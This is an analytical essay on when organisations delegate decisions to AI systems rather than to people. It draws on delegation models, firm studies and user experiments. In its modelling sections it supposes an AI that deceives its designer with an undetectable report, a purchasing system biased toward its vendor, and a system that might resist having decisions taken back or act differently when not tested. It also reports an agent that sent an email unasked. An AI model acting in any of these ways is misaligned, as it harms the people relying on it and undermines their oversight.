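Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives Athey's example of managers who prefer to hire people who look like them. An unbiased AI would prompt them to read every application to argue for their own candidates, but that effort doesn't help an owner who wants fair hiring. If the owner lets the AI overrule the managers, they lose their motivation. Athey says that even when an AI decides better, a firm may want to "let humans be in charge because that motivates them to pay attention". A firm can therefore have good reason not to give a decision to an AI, even one it trusts completely.

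### An AI that may be hostile

The director could compare the biased AI with the manager because he knew how often the AI went wrong. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who cannot tell whether an AI wants to help or to do harm. In their main example, which is medical, the designer chooses which facts about patients the AI may use, and then treats patients according to its report. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0.

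Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the AI learns exactly which patients these are. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer gets a payoff of 0.4. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known overall rate and the designer cannot detect the lie. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom need treatment, and gets −0.6.

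The designer can limit the damage by giving the AI a fact that singles out only about 20% of patients. The designer then gains at most 0.2 from an aligned AI and loses at most 0.2 to a hostile one. If p is the probability that the AI is hostile, the expected payoffs are 0.4 − p with full access, 0.2 − 0.4p with limited access and 0 with none. Full access is best while p is below a third, limited access between a third and a half, and no access above a half. For conditions that fewer than a third of patients have, limited access is never best, so the designer should give full access while p is below a half and none above it.

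More information makes an aligned AI more useful and a hostile one more dangerous, so better information does not by itself justify giving an AI more influence. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the hostile AI knows everything and always aims for the worst outcome. If misalignment were milder than this, a designer could accept a higher probability of it.

An AI system's ability may also be related to its alignment. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) find that a principal can tailor permissions to each system if abler systems are less biased. If abler systems are more biased, the principal can do no better than giving every system the same set of permitted actions.

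### Every decision, or only some

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent, and when only some. She may be unsure how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and how wide its reach is.

They begin with an agent that shares her values and differs only in its beliefs. She totally trusts this agent if, whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t:

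E[X | the agent's estimate of X ≥ t] ≥ t

The E on the left stands for what she expects. Someone can have total trust in an agent without copying its estimates. *Local Trust*, part of a series of blog posts on the idea, gives the example of a slightly overconfident forecaster. When she says the chance of rain is 75%, it rains 70% of the time. On other days she is certain of rain, and she is always right. It rains on 75% of all the days when she says 75% or more. Someone who knew this would not adopt her figure of 75%, but he would never do worse by letting her decide on a bet about rain than by deciding without her. This would give him no reason to let her choose his investments.

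*Deference done better* (Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues, 2021) proves that a principal should be willing to hand every decision to an agent with the same values if and only if she totally trusts it. Herrmann and colleagues then let the values differ. In that case, delegating every decision is rational only if the principal would rank the options as the agent does once she learned its beliefs and values, whichever of the possible agents it turned out to be. They call this near-perfect alignment.

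The proof requires only one pair of options that the principal and the agent would rank differently. The principal might face a choice between those two, and delegating it would leave her worse off. The agent's better knowledge on other decisions cannot compensate, because universal delegation requires her to do at least as well on each decision separately. For example, suppose a purchasing system has complete information about machine parts but favours its vendor's products by 1% of the price. It picks the wrong part whenever a rival's equally good part is less than 1% cheaper. The firm never loses more than 1% on an order, but the system still fails the test for universal delegation.

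The theorem also depends on technical assumptions, including a very wide range of options and an agent that is certain of its own beliefs and values. It rules out giving the agent unlimited discretion, which few firms would give even to a chief executive. It is more useful for an organisation to know how much misalignment it can accept in a particular class of decisions.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which the answer is "less than Bob has". Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She does best to open it, which gives her 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two values that the box does not hold. If he shared her values, he would leave the box shut on learning that it did not hold 8, since −5 and 3 average −1, and open it on learning that it did not hold −5 or did not hold 3. Alice would then get 2.33 on average across all cases.

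But opening the box gives Bob either 4 more or 3 less than it gives Alice, with equal probability. In the first case he always opens it, so his information doesn't affect his choice. In the second he opens it only if he has ruled out −5, and he leaves too many good boxes closed. If Alice delegates, her average payoff is 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should decide for herself even though Bob knows more.

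Alice would have lost nothing if Bob's bias had been smaller. Depending on what Bob learns, the box is worth 5.5, 1.5 or −1 to her on average. He would make the same choices as an aligned agent if he got up to 1 more than Alice from opening it, or up to 1.5 less. In this one decision, Alice can give authority to an agent whose values differ noticeably from hers and still get the full benefit of his knowledge.

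Herrmann and colleagues compare delegating only with deciding alone. Alice could also ask Bob what he had learned and then decide for herself. If he reported honestly, this would give her 2.33 whatever his values were. A biased human expert has a reason to slant such a report, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. An AI that reported honestly despite having somewhat different aims would be more useful as an adviser than as a decision-maker, at least when someone had time to consider its advice.

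### Wider reach

An agent may also be able to do things that its principal cannot. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can reach three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. She leaves the third one shut, so a random draw from her three boxes brings her 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he can also reach two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5, so a random draw from his five brings him 1.9 on average.

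Because of the gap between 1.9 and 0.67, Alice can still gain from using Bob when he is somewhat misaligned. He could keep up to about 1.23 per draw for himself before she would be better off without him. A firm might similarly accept a purchasing system that favours the company that sold it, if the system can also buy from thousands of suppliers that staff don't have time to contact.

Wider reach helps so much here because both of the extra boxes are good. Suppose Bob could also reach a sixth box that would certainly lose Alice 20. If he shared her values, he would leave it shut and the average would be 1.58, still well above what she gets alone, but if he wanted it open, the average would be −1.75. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that reach can make things much worse. So an agent with wide reach needs closer alignment than one that can only do what its principal could have done, unless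 the principal can restrict what it reaches.

### Authority that changes with the evidence

When decisions are small and frequent, a principal can learn by trial and error whether to delegate them to an agent. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a principal who repeatedly chose between delegating and deciding alone tended to settle on the better policy. They warn that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise.

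*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a way to adjust an AI's authority continuously. The organisation keeps an independently validated reference process and gives the AI's recommendation a weight between 0 and 1. If the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares, the reference process recommends 40%, and the AI's weight is 0.25, then 45% of the fund goes into shares. This suits decisions about quantities better than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hire a candidate, which have no intermediate option.

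The weight depends partly on a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C

H is the organisation's uncertainty about current conditions, D is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the loss it expects. Suppose conditions are either calm, with no loss, or in crisis, with a loss of 1. If the organisation has estimated a 20% chance of crisis for some time, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.14. If that estimate suddenly jumps to 40%, Belief-at-Risk triples to about 0.43.

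Dixon proves that, other things being equal, the AI's weight never rises when Belief-at-Risk rises and never falls when the quality of its evidence improves. A change in the AI's stated confidence has no effect unless something else changes with it. These results mostly restate the design. The first follows because the organisation incurs a penalty equal to the AI's weight times Belief-at-Risk, and Dixon assumes that nothing else offsets it. The second follows because Dixon assumes that better evidence makes a higher weight more valuable. The results show that the policy is consistent with its aims, which is useful for an auditor, but not that an organisation would benefit from adopting it.

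Dixon ran 500 simulations for each of four kinds of AI, and the table gives the average annual return on the simulated investments.

| Kind of AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy helped most with the fragile AI, where the largest fall in the portfolio's value averaged 12.5%, compared with 34.8% when the AI acted alone. With the perfect AI, the policy lowered returns by 2.8 percentage points a year. Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler rules and found that it scored best with every kind of AI except a persistently poor one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score was a measure of good governance much like the one the policy is built to maximise. On risk-adjusted investment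 returns, the policy tied for first with a rule that used the AI's stated confidence. Dixon also tested the policy on historical market data with stored AI outputs, but not on AI systems in live use.

The policy has no term for the AI's values. It bases an AI's authority on the quality of its evidence and recommendations, so an AI with the wrong aims would gain authority as long as its record was good. A record of small decisions is weak evidence about how such an AI would behave once it had more to gain. Dixon's penalty for departing from the reference process would limit the damage, but it also applies when the AI is right and the reference process is wrong.

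### Rational principals and actual organisations

Herrmann and colleagues call their framework a "normative benchmark", meaning it describes how a rational principal should delegate. They assume that both sides have consistent beliefs and always choose what they expect to be best. They accept that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks, whose preferences may change with context.

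The calculations also need numbers that organisations seldom have. In the example with the biased AI, the decision goes to the manager if µ is 0.70 and to the AI if it is 0.75. A finance director with records of a few dozen past purchases could not tell which value was right. He might rely instead on the vendor's reputation or a bad experience with an earlier system, and the models do not cover how he would do this.

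A firm might refuse to let an accurate AI decide because it doubts the AI's values or because its managers enjoy being in charge. The models add another possible reason, which is that the firm wants its staff to stay alert. A firm that does let the AI decide may do so because it trusts the AI, or only because it trusts its managers less.

Each of these models also has a single principal with one set of aims. If that principal were the production manager who got her £80,000 part through two £40,000 orders, the AI that placed them would count as well aligned. Dixon's model comes closest to representing an institution because it penalises departures from the reference process, but distance from a recommended number cannot fully represent an organisation's duties and lines of accountability.

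None of the models includes a competitor. Rivals that let AI systems decide would lower the director's payoff from deciding alone, so he might rationally accept a bias he would otherwise refuse.

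## How trust and ability decide who holds authority among people

Most of these models predict that a principal gives more authority to agents she trusts, and many predict that she gives more to more capable agents. Economists can check both predictions, at least roughly, because companies have long delegated authority to people.

### Trust and the freedom of plant managers

*The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) tests whether firms from more trusting places delegate more. In 2006, interviewers at the London School of Economics telephoned plant managers at almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in twelve countries. They asked how much each manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who actually made decisions about hiring a shop-floor worker, launching a product, and sales and marketing.

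The interviewers based their scores more on managers' real authority than on their formal authority. On a scale from 1 to 5, a manager got a 4 if he or she needed a signature to hire someone but headquarters had never refused a request. If headquarters agreed about 80% of the time, the score was 3. The managers did not know that anyone was scoring them, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' finances. The measure is still noisy. When different interviewers called a second manager at 72 of the firms, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.51.

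Bloom and colleagues measured trust as the share of people around a firm's headquarters who told the World Values Survey that "most people can be trusted". This ranged from 13% in Assam, India, to 76% in Norrland, Sweden. Where trust was 12 percentage points higher, plant managers' autonomy was 0.15 standard deviations higher, or 0.07 after adjusting for country, industry, firm size, workers' education and many other factors. Bloom and colleagues call the effect large, but a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the differences in autonomy between firms. The real link could be much stronger, though, because a regional average is a crude measure of how much a chief executive trusts a particular plant manager.

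Their model explains why trust should matter. A chief executive trains plant managers to handle common problems and takes the rare ones herself. Let F be the share of problems that the managers handle, and λ the share of those that they handle properly. She solves everything that reaches her, so the share of problems that come out right is:

1 − F(1 − λ)

Suppose the head of a firm has time to run ten plants if she handles every fifth problem herself and leaves the rest to managers, or twenty if she handles every tenth. Each plant costs 0.5 to run and produces 1 if every problem is handled properly. If managers act properly 90% of the time, she earns 4.2 from ten plants and 8.2 from twenty. If they do so only 40% of the time, she earns 0.2 from ten plants and loses 0.8 on twenty. Trust therefore limits how large the firm can grow as well as how much she delegates. In the data, firms were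 about 30% larger in regions where trust was 12 points higher.

Trust also seems to matter less when the chief executive can watch the plant manager. Its estimated effect on the study's scale was 0.96 when they worked at different sites and 0.29 when they shared a site. The second estimate is too small to distinguish from zero.

Trusting regions might differ from others in some way that the adjustments miss. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at 422 foreign-owned plants, using surveys of how much people in one country trust people in another. They found, for example, that French companies typically give more freedom to plants in Belgium, which the French tend to trust, than to plants in Britain, which they do not. The pattern remained after adjusting for the parent company's country and the plant's country, so neither a French preference for central control nor something peculiar to Britain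 can explain it.

Successful delegation may create trust between two countries, rather than the reverse. To address this, the researchers used the similarity of the countries' religions, which mostly goes back centuries, as an instrument, meaning something that changes trust but should affect delegation only through trust. The estimated effect of trust nearly doubled, and the result held after accounting for distance, colonial links, language and legal origin. But a shared religion could also help managers understand one another, which would make delegation easier whether or not they trusted each other.

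A taste for being in charge could also explain why trust and delegation go together, since people who like hierarchy may both trust less and delegate less. Dessein and Holden cite experiments in which people gave up expected earnings to keep control of a decision. They also point out that plant managers' autonomy correlates closely with attitudes to hierarchy in a survey of IBM staff around the world. Comparing regions within a country removes national differences in this taste, but not local ones.

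"Trust" here covers competence as well as values. Bloom and colleagues' main example is a chief executive who fears that a plant manager will take bribes from equipment sellers, but they acknowledge that she might instead fear that the manager will make an honest mistake. Plants with better-educated workers also had more autonomy, so people are probably given more authority when they are more able.

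Plant managers who reported more competitors had more freedom, which gives some support to the rival claim that competition forces firms to delegate. But adjusting for competition barely changed the estimated effect of trust, from 0.60 to 0.59. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms* (Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2013), a survey of the field, lists competition and workers' skills alongside trust as factors in delegation. If trust lets firms grow, competition may favour firms that can trust their managers over firms that delegate without that trust.

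Later research has mostly measured employees' trust in management rather than management's trust in employees. Meagher and Wait (2018), in *Worker (dis)trust in management and the delegation of real authority*, compared employees within the same workplaces, which controls for differences in management quality and company culture. Employees who distrusted management were less likely to have real authority. The published version, *Worker Trust in Management and Delegation in Organizations*, also uses the trust of similar workers in another country as an instrument, to check that the result did not arise simply because having authority makes people more trusting. In *Successful delegation has one key ingredient*, Wait reports that trust had a larger effect than occupation or education.

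These results concern whether the agent trusts the principal, while the claim about AI concerns whether the principal trusts the agent. A worker who distrusts her boss may refuse extra responsibility, or the boss may expect her to misuse it. The equivalent for software is unclear.

### How intelligent the people in charge are

Sweden used to test nearly every man at 18 for military service. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched the test results of 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

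The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists interviewed each man and gave him a "noncognitive" score, which was higher if he seemed independent, outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. The table shows how the median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) compared with other men. The last column shows each trait's weight in predicting who becomes a chief executive of any company.

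| Trait at 18 | Share of men the median large-company chief executive outscored | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | |

Height did not matter more than abstract intelligence for these men, contrary to Patel's guess. His broader point has more support, because noncognitive ability had almost twice the weight of cognitive ability.

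Intelligence does not seem to be the main thing that puts people in charge of large companies. Only 17% of the large-company chief executives in the study got the top cognitive score. Companies could have filled every post with top scorers, since the study's figures imply that about 150 of the men ran companies this large, while about 4% of all the men, or some 50,000, got that score. Some of the cleverest men surely preferred medicine or research. But for every large-company chief executive, Adams and colleagues count more than 100 men in lower management who had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive.

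Intelligence could also work as a threshold, so that a manager needs a certain amount and gains nothing from more. Adams and colleagues suggest that high scores on the three traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient. For cognitive ability alone, "necessary" is too strong, since 31% of the large-company chief executives scored in the range covering the lower three quarters of men. But the benefit of a higher score does seem to shrink. Compared with men in that range, those in the next 13% were nearly six times as likely to run a large company, and those in the top 12% nearly eight times. With so few chief executives, the difference between six and eight could be due to chance. Across the whole sample, though, scores on the traits rise steadily with company size and chief executive pay, with no obvious point at which higher scores stop mattering.

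Evidence on earnings fits a threshold better. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes another Swedish study, which followed 59,387 men for eleven years. According to *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, the study found that average cognitive ability was essentially the same across the top tenth of earners. But high pay doesn't always come with authority, since a surgeon, for example, can earn a great deal while managing hardly anyone.

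The evidence suggests that intelligence is one of several traits useful for leadership. *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), a meta-analysis of 151 samples, found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. Even at the higher figure, intelligence accounts for only about 7% of the differences in leadership. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) note that an earlier analysis found similar correlations, from 0.16 to 0.24, between personality traits and effective leadership. They warn that these studies looked at one kind of trait at a time, so the effects may overlap.

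The link between intelligence and leadership was stronger when researchers measured how intelligent a leader seemed to others than when they used a written test. People may give authority to those who seem capable, or they may assume that those with authority are capable. Either tendency would be a problem for a firm choosing an AI system, because a fluent system can seem more capable than it is.

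None of this shows that trust accounts for the rest. The Swedish psychologists asked about responsibility and emotional stability, which are close to reliability, but not about whether a man would put the owners' interests ahead of his own. Being outgoing and taking the initiative may be further kinds of ability. The scores show only that abstract intelligence does not settle who is in charge, and ability in general still might.

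### When owners pass over abler candidates

Family firms are a better test of whether owners accept less able leaders in return for something else. In Sweden, chief executives of companies without a controlling family scored about half a standard deviation (7 or 8 IQ points) higher on cognitive tests than founders or heirs who ran family firms. Family firms tend to be smaller, but Adams and colleagues found a similar pattern after adjusting for size. They suggest that heirs may make up for lower scores with connections and early experience of the business.

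In *Inside the Family Firm*, Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006) used 5,334 changes of chief executive in Denmark to test whether firms that appoint a relative of the departing chief executive do as well as others. A third of the firms chose a relative. A simple comparison is misleading because firms that chose a relative were smaller and more profitable to begin with, and a firm in trouble may be more likely to look for an outsider.

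Bennedsen and colleagues therefore used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child as an instrument for family succession. A relative took over in 39.0% of cases when the first child was a boy and 29.4% when it was a girl. The two groups of firms were alike in size, age and earlier profits, and the families were alike in number of children and divorces.

After the change, annual operating profit fell by roughly 1% of assets in the firms with a first-born son, compared with those with a first-born daughter. The child's sex changed the choice of successor in only about one firm in ten, so the effect in those firms must be about ten times as large. The estimate depends on the method, but Bennedsen and colleagues conclude that choosing a relative lowered profit by at least four percentage points, a very large loss when average profit in the sample was 6.5% of assets. The damage was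 greatest in fast-growing industries, industries with highly skilled workers and relatively large firms. Firms run by relatives went bankrupt or into liquidation no less often than other firms, so the relatives were not running them more cautiously.

The estimate applies only to firms where the child's sex determined whether a relative took over. Bennedsen and colleagues found no clear loss in industries where family successions are common, perhaps because relatives are better suited to running those firms.

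Families were therefore choosing successors on something other than ability. There is reason to doubt that it was trust, because a first-born daughter should be as loyal to the family as a first-born son, yet families were more likely to appoint a relative when the first-born was a son. Tradition, or a father's wish to see his son in charge, would explain this better. These owners may have been willing to accept the financial cost of a family successor without believing that an outsider would cheat them.

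An owner can also protect himself without appointing a relative. Bennedsen and colleagues looked separately at firms where a member of the departing chief executive's family stayed on the board. Outsiders outperformed relatives by almost the same amount there, so some families could keep some control and still benefit from an abler manager. Unlike the rulers in the loyalty–competence models, Danish owners also have strong courts to limit what an outsider can take from them. Bennedsen and colleagues suggest that this is one reason only a third of successions went to relatives.

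### How far the comparison carries to AI

People who receive authority usually have something to lose. IZA World of Labor explains that managers and employees can trust each other when keeping an informal agreement is worth more to both in the long run than breaking it. Suppose a supplier offers a purchasing manager a £20,000 bribe. If she has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and losing a career worth £300,000 to her, her expected loss is £30,000, so she should refuse even if she has no scruples.

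An AI purchasing system has no career to protect. The firm can replace it, but that threat deters the system only if staying in use is one of its goals, and a system that pursued this goal strongly might resist when the firm tried to take a decision back. The firm cannot sue the system, but it can sue the vendor or stop buying from it, so the vendor's reputation may partly replace the employee's. Firms might therefore trust AI systems from some companies or countries more than others, much as French firms trust their Belgian plants more than their British ones.

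AI systems are much easier to test than people. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in n independent trials, a firm can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. A manager who has made 60 large purchases without a serious mistake could still have an error rate of up to 5%. A firm can run an AI system through 3,000 simulated purchases before giving it any authority, and a clean record would lower that limit to 0.1%. However, the lower limit holds only if the simulated purchases resemble the real ones and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An employee's record has the advantage of coming from real purchases, some with real temptations.

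Copying increases both the value of a good AI system and the danger of a bad one. Good plant managers are scarce, but a firm that finds a system it can trust can use it in forty plants at once. If a supplier then learns how to mislead the system in one plant, the same trick will probably work in the other thirty-nine. Forty human managers would make different mistakes, and some of them might notice what the supplier was doing.

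In the stock example, the finance director had to take the manager's bias as given. With an AI system, he could ask the vendor to reduce the bias by retraining it. But retraining may also change the system's behaviour in other ways, so its earlier record becomes weaker evidence of how it will behave. A software update could change a system far more suddenly than a promotion usually changes a manager's character.

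The finding about shared sites suggests that trust might matter less for AI than for people. Software can record everything it does, so the principal is in a similar position to a chief executive who works next door to the plant manager. But the principal still has to read the record, and the head of purchasing with two hundred orders a day doesn't have time.

The evidence on intelligence is the least useful guide to AI. The correlation of 0.27 comes from comparing people with one another, and even the most intelligent people can read only a limited number of contracts in a day. It cannot show how much authority a firm would give to a system that can read far more.

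## Experiments on when people let an AI decide

Plant managers and chief executives differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to say why one has more authority than another. In an experiment, researchers can set how accurate an AI system is, or which values it expresses, and see whether people let it decide. The early experiments were mostly about forecasts. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better, a tendency they named algorithm aversion. In 2018 they found that people became much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came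 from an algorithm rather than from people.

A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), tries to reconcile the two. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI would seem in each study's setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable than a human and the task needed no personal touch, as with sales forecasts. If either condition fails, aversion follows, says Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. Seeming capable was therefore not enough to make people prefer AI, but the second condition concerns the task, not the AI's values. Aversion is also fairly weak overall. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) put it at 0.21 standard deviations on average and argue that it is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

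### When accuracy is all that matters

Preferring AI in general is different from letting it make a particular decision. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 American adults were given an AI assistant for three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

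People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. By the study's estimates, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for someone who put the AI's accuracy at 90% as for someone equally confident in their own ability who put it at 30%. People delegated less when they were more confident in their own ability, though this effect was somewhat smaller.

Participants were slow to learn how accurate the AI was. After each answer they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen nine of its answers. One wrong answer should lower her estimate to 54%, but at the average rate in the study it would fall only to about 57%. An organisation whose staff learn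 this slowly will take too long to stop using a bad system or to give a good one more authority.

Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between unrelated tasks. Participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Mayer and colleagues treat ability as specific to a domain, but these participants did so only partly. A manager who likes how an AI system writes emails might be too ready to let it choose suppliers. Before the AI had answered anything, participants also estimated its accuracy 8 points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

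These results support the view that people give an AI authority based on how capable they believe it is. But the experiment could hardly have shown that anything else matters. A sentence is either grammatical or not, and an assistant that checks grammar has no interests of its own, so participants had no reason to ask whose interests it served.

### Advisers built from a person's own values

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied values instead. They asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to complete a 21-item questionnaire about what mattered to them, and used the answers to build three AI advisers for each person. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each a conflict between two values, along with each adviser's replies.

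One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. For someone who ranks kindness above achievement, the advisers replied as follows:

- **Both aligned:** go, because being there shows Maya that you care.
- **Decision aligned:** go, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation.
- **Reasons aligned:** stay home, because caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself.

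Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about each dilemma. For each of a set of new tasks, they then said which adviser, if any, they would consult or allow to act for them. Three of the tasks were personal, such as making an apology, and three affected other people, such as screening job candidates. Participants also saw messages from friends who wanted advice. They could write the reply themselves or let an adviser draft it for them to review.

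The table shows how often participants refused every adviser, and how the remaining choices divided among the three.

| Role | No adviser | Both aligned | Decision aligned | Reasons aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma | Not an option | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Consult on a personal matter | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Consult on a matter that affects others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Draft a reply | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
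| Act on a personal matter | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Act on a matter that affects others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

Across all tasks, refusals rose from 12% for consulting to 27% for drafting and 38% for acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable, because both used the same six tasks, while drafting used different ones.

When participants only wanted advice, they preferred an adviser that shared their values but recommended a different option from their own. Park and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice partly to hear an alternative. This preference faded when the adviser would also act, and no clear favourite emerged. Participants who were willing to let an adviser act did not favour the one that shared both their values and their choice.

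This supports the claim that alignment is not enough for people to give an adviser authority. Every participant could have picked an adviser whose decisions and reasons both matched their measured values, but in 38% of cases they let nobody act.

Two problems weaken this support. The questionnaire measured general values, and someone who ranks kindness above achievement may still want to stay home and prepare. For that person, the "fully aligned" adviser recommended the wrong thing, and the adviser with aligned reasons was the better match. Participants also never saw how the advisers would handle the new tasks. Sound advice about a birthday party is little evidence that a system can screen job candidates, so people may have refused because they doubted its ability. The refusals are therefore also consistent with the view that only ability matters.

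The study cannot show that alignment is necessary for people to let an AI act, because all three advisers shared either the participant's favoured decision or the participant's reasons. Park and colleagues had written a fourth reply to each dilemma, with the other decision and the other value behind it, but each participant saw only three. If they had included a fourth adviser that shared neither, and almost nobody had let it act, that would have been some evidence that alignment is necessary.

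The choices participants did make point slightly the other way, since about two thirds of their decisions to let an adviser act went to one that was misaligned in its decisions or its reasons. But the estimates are rough, and the fully aligned adviser's true lead over either of the others could be as large as 11 to 13 percentage points. The tasks were also hypothetical. No adviser actually sent an apology or rejected a candidate, so choosing a misaligned one had no real consequences.

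People with stronger values were more reluctant to use the advisers at all. The third of participants with the clearest priorities refused every draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. This counts against the idea that shared values are the main reason people give an AI authority, since people with firm values should then have been the keenest on an adviser that shared them. Park and colleagues present this result as exploratory, and they found no reliable link between the strength of people's values and their refusal to let an adviser act.

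### The step from drafting to sending

Reluctance to let AI act also appears when people use a working agent. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates did five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
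| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without asking, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent took an action the user would not have authorised, even if it did so competently.

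They suggest that the students reacted more to an action being irreversible and visible to someone else than to the size of the stakes. A mistake over the final assignment would have done more harm than a clumsy email, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first. A simpler explanation is that the agent only gave advice in the submission task, naming the right file for the student to hand in, whereas in the email task it acted itself. The email also got the lowest score for success, so doubts about quality may explain some of the drop in trust, though probably not the much larger rise in demand for approval.

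Fourteen of the 20 students rated the agent more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 rated it riskier. For these students, greater ability was a reason for more supervision, presumably because an agent with access to email might send the wrong messages.

People's reluctance to let an AI decide can fade with use. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten people at a university to schedule a seminar with the help of an AI agent on two consecutive days, while other AI systems played the invited speakers. The agent proposed each step, drafted the emails and stopped to ask the user when a reply fell outside its rules. For example, if a speaker wanted to present by video, the agent asked whether that was acceptable and kept the answer as a rule.

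On a seven-point scale, comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. Comfort with letting it draft and send them rose from about 3 to 4.3, still below the starting level for drafting alone. Participants did not become more willing to let it send clarification emails, in which the agent has to notice that something is unclear and ask about it, though a study of ten people could have missed a change. One participant said these emails needed a second look because they usually fall outside the plan and the rules.

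Long and colleagues had no comparison group, and they recruited partly through personal contacts, who may have wanted the system to do well. But the participants' comments show how real authority can shift to a system without any change in formal authority. One planned to spend less time the next day checking replies one by one. Another skimmed most of the system's output because it flagged uncertain cases. In a separate test on 100 messages, the flagging was right 93% of the time. Some of the errors were presumably false alarms, but a user who reads only flagged output will not see the problems the system misses.

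Long and colleagues also gave the agent to two doctoral students, who used it to organise three real academic events. Each student first spent more than two hours rehearsing with simulated speakers, but still kept the right to approve everything the agent did.

### What people will pay to stay in charge

A preference for being in charge, like that of the principals in Dessein and Holden's model, could also explain some refusals. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this preference in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants stated how well an agent would have to perform before they would hand over a decision. At that level of performance, keeping the decision and handing it over should be worth the same to the participant. The researchers later offered the same people the two resulting gambles with no decision attached, and measured how much each gamble was worth to them.

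Suppose a woman will delegate only if the agent's choice gives her a gamble she values at £11, although deciding herself gives her one she values at £10. She is giving up £1 to stay in charge. Most participants gave up something in this way. Fear of risk cannot explain this, because a cautious person would discount the same gamble equally whoever made the decision. Distrust cannot explain it either, because the £11 already takes the agent's performance into account.

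Such a preference would slow delegation to AI without stopping it. In the example, an agent whose choice was worth £12 would get the decision. The advantage an agent needs may also depend on whose money is at stake. An owner who keeps a decision because she enjoys making it loses her own money, while a manager loses mostly the firm's. Companies often decide through committees, and experiments suggest that teams that agree easily place little or no value on holding the decision, while teams that argue over it value it highly.

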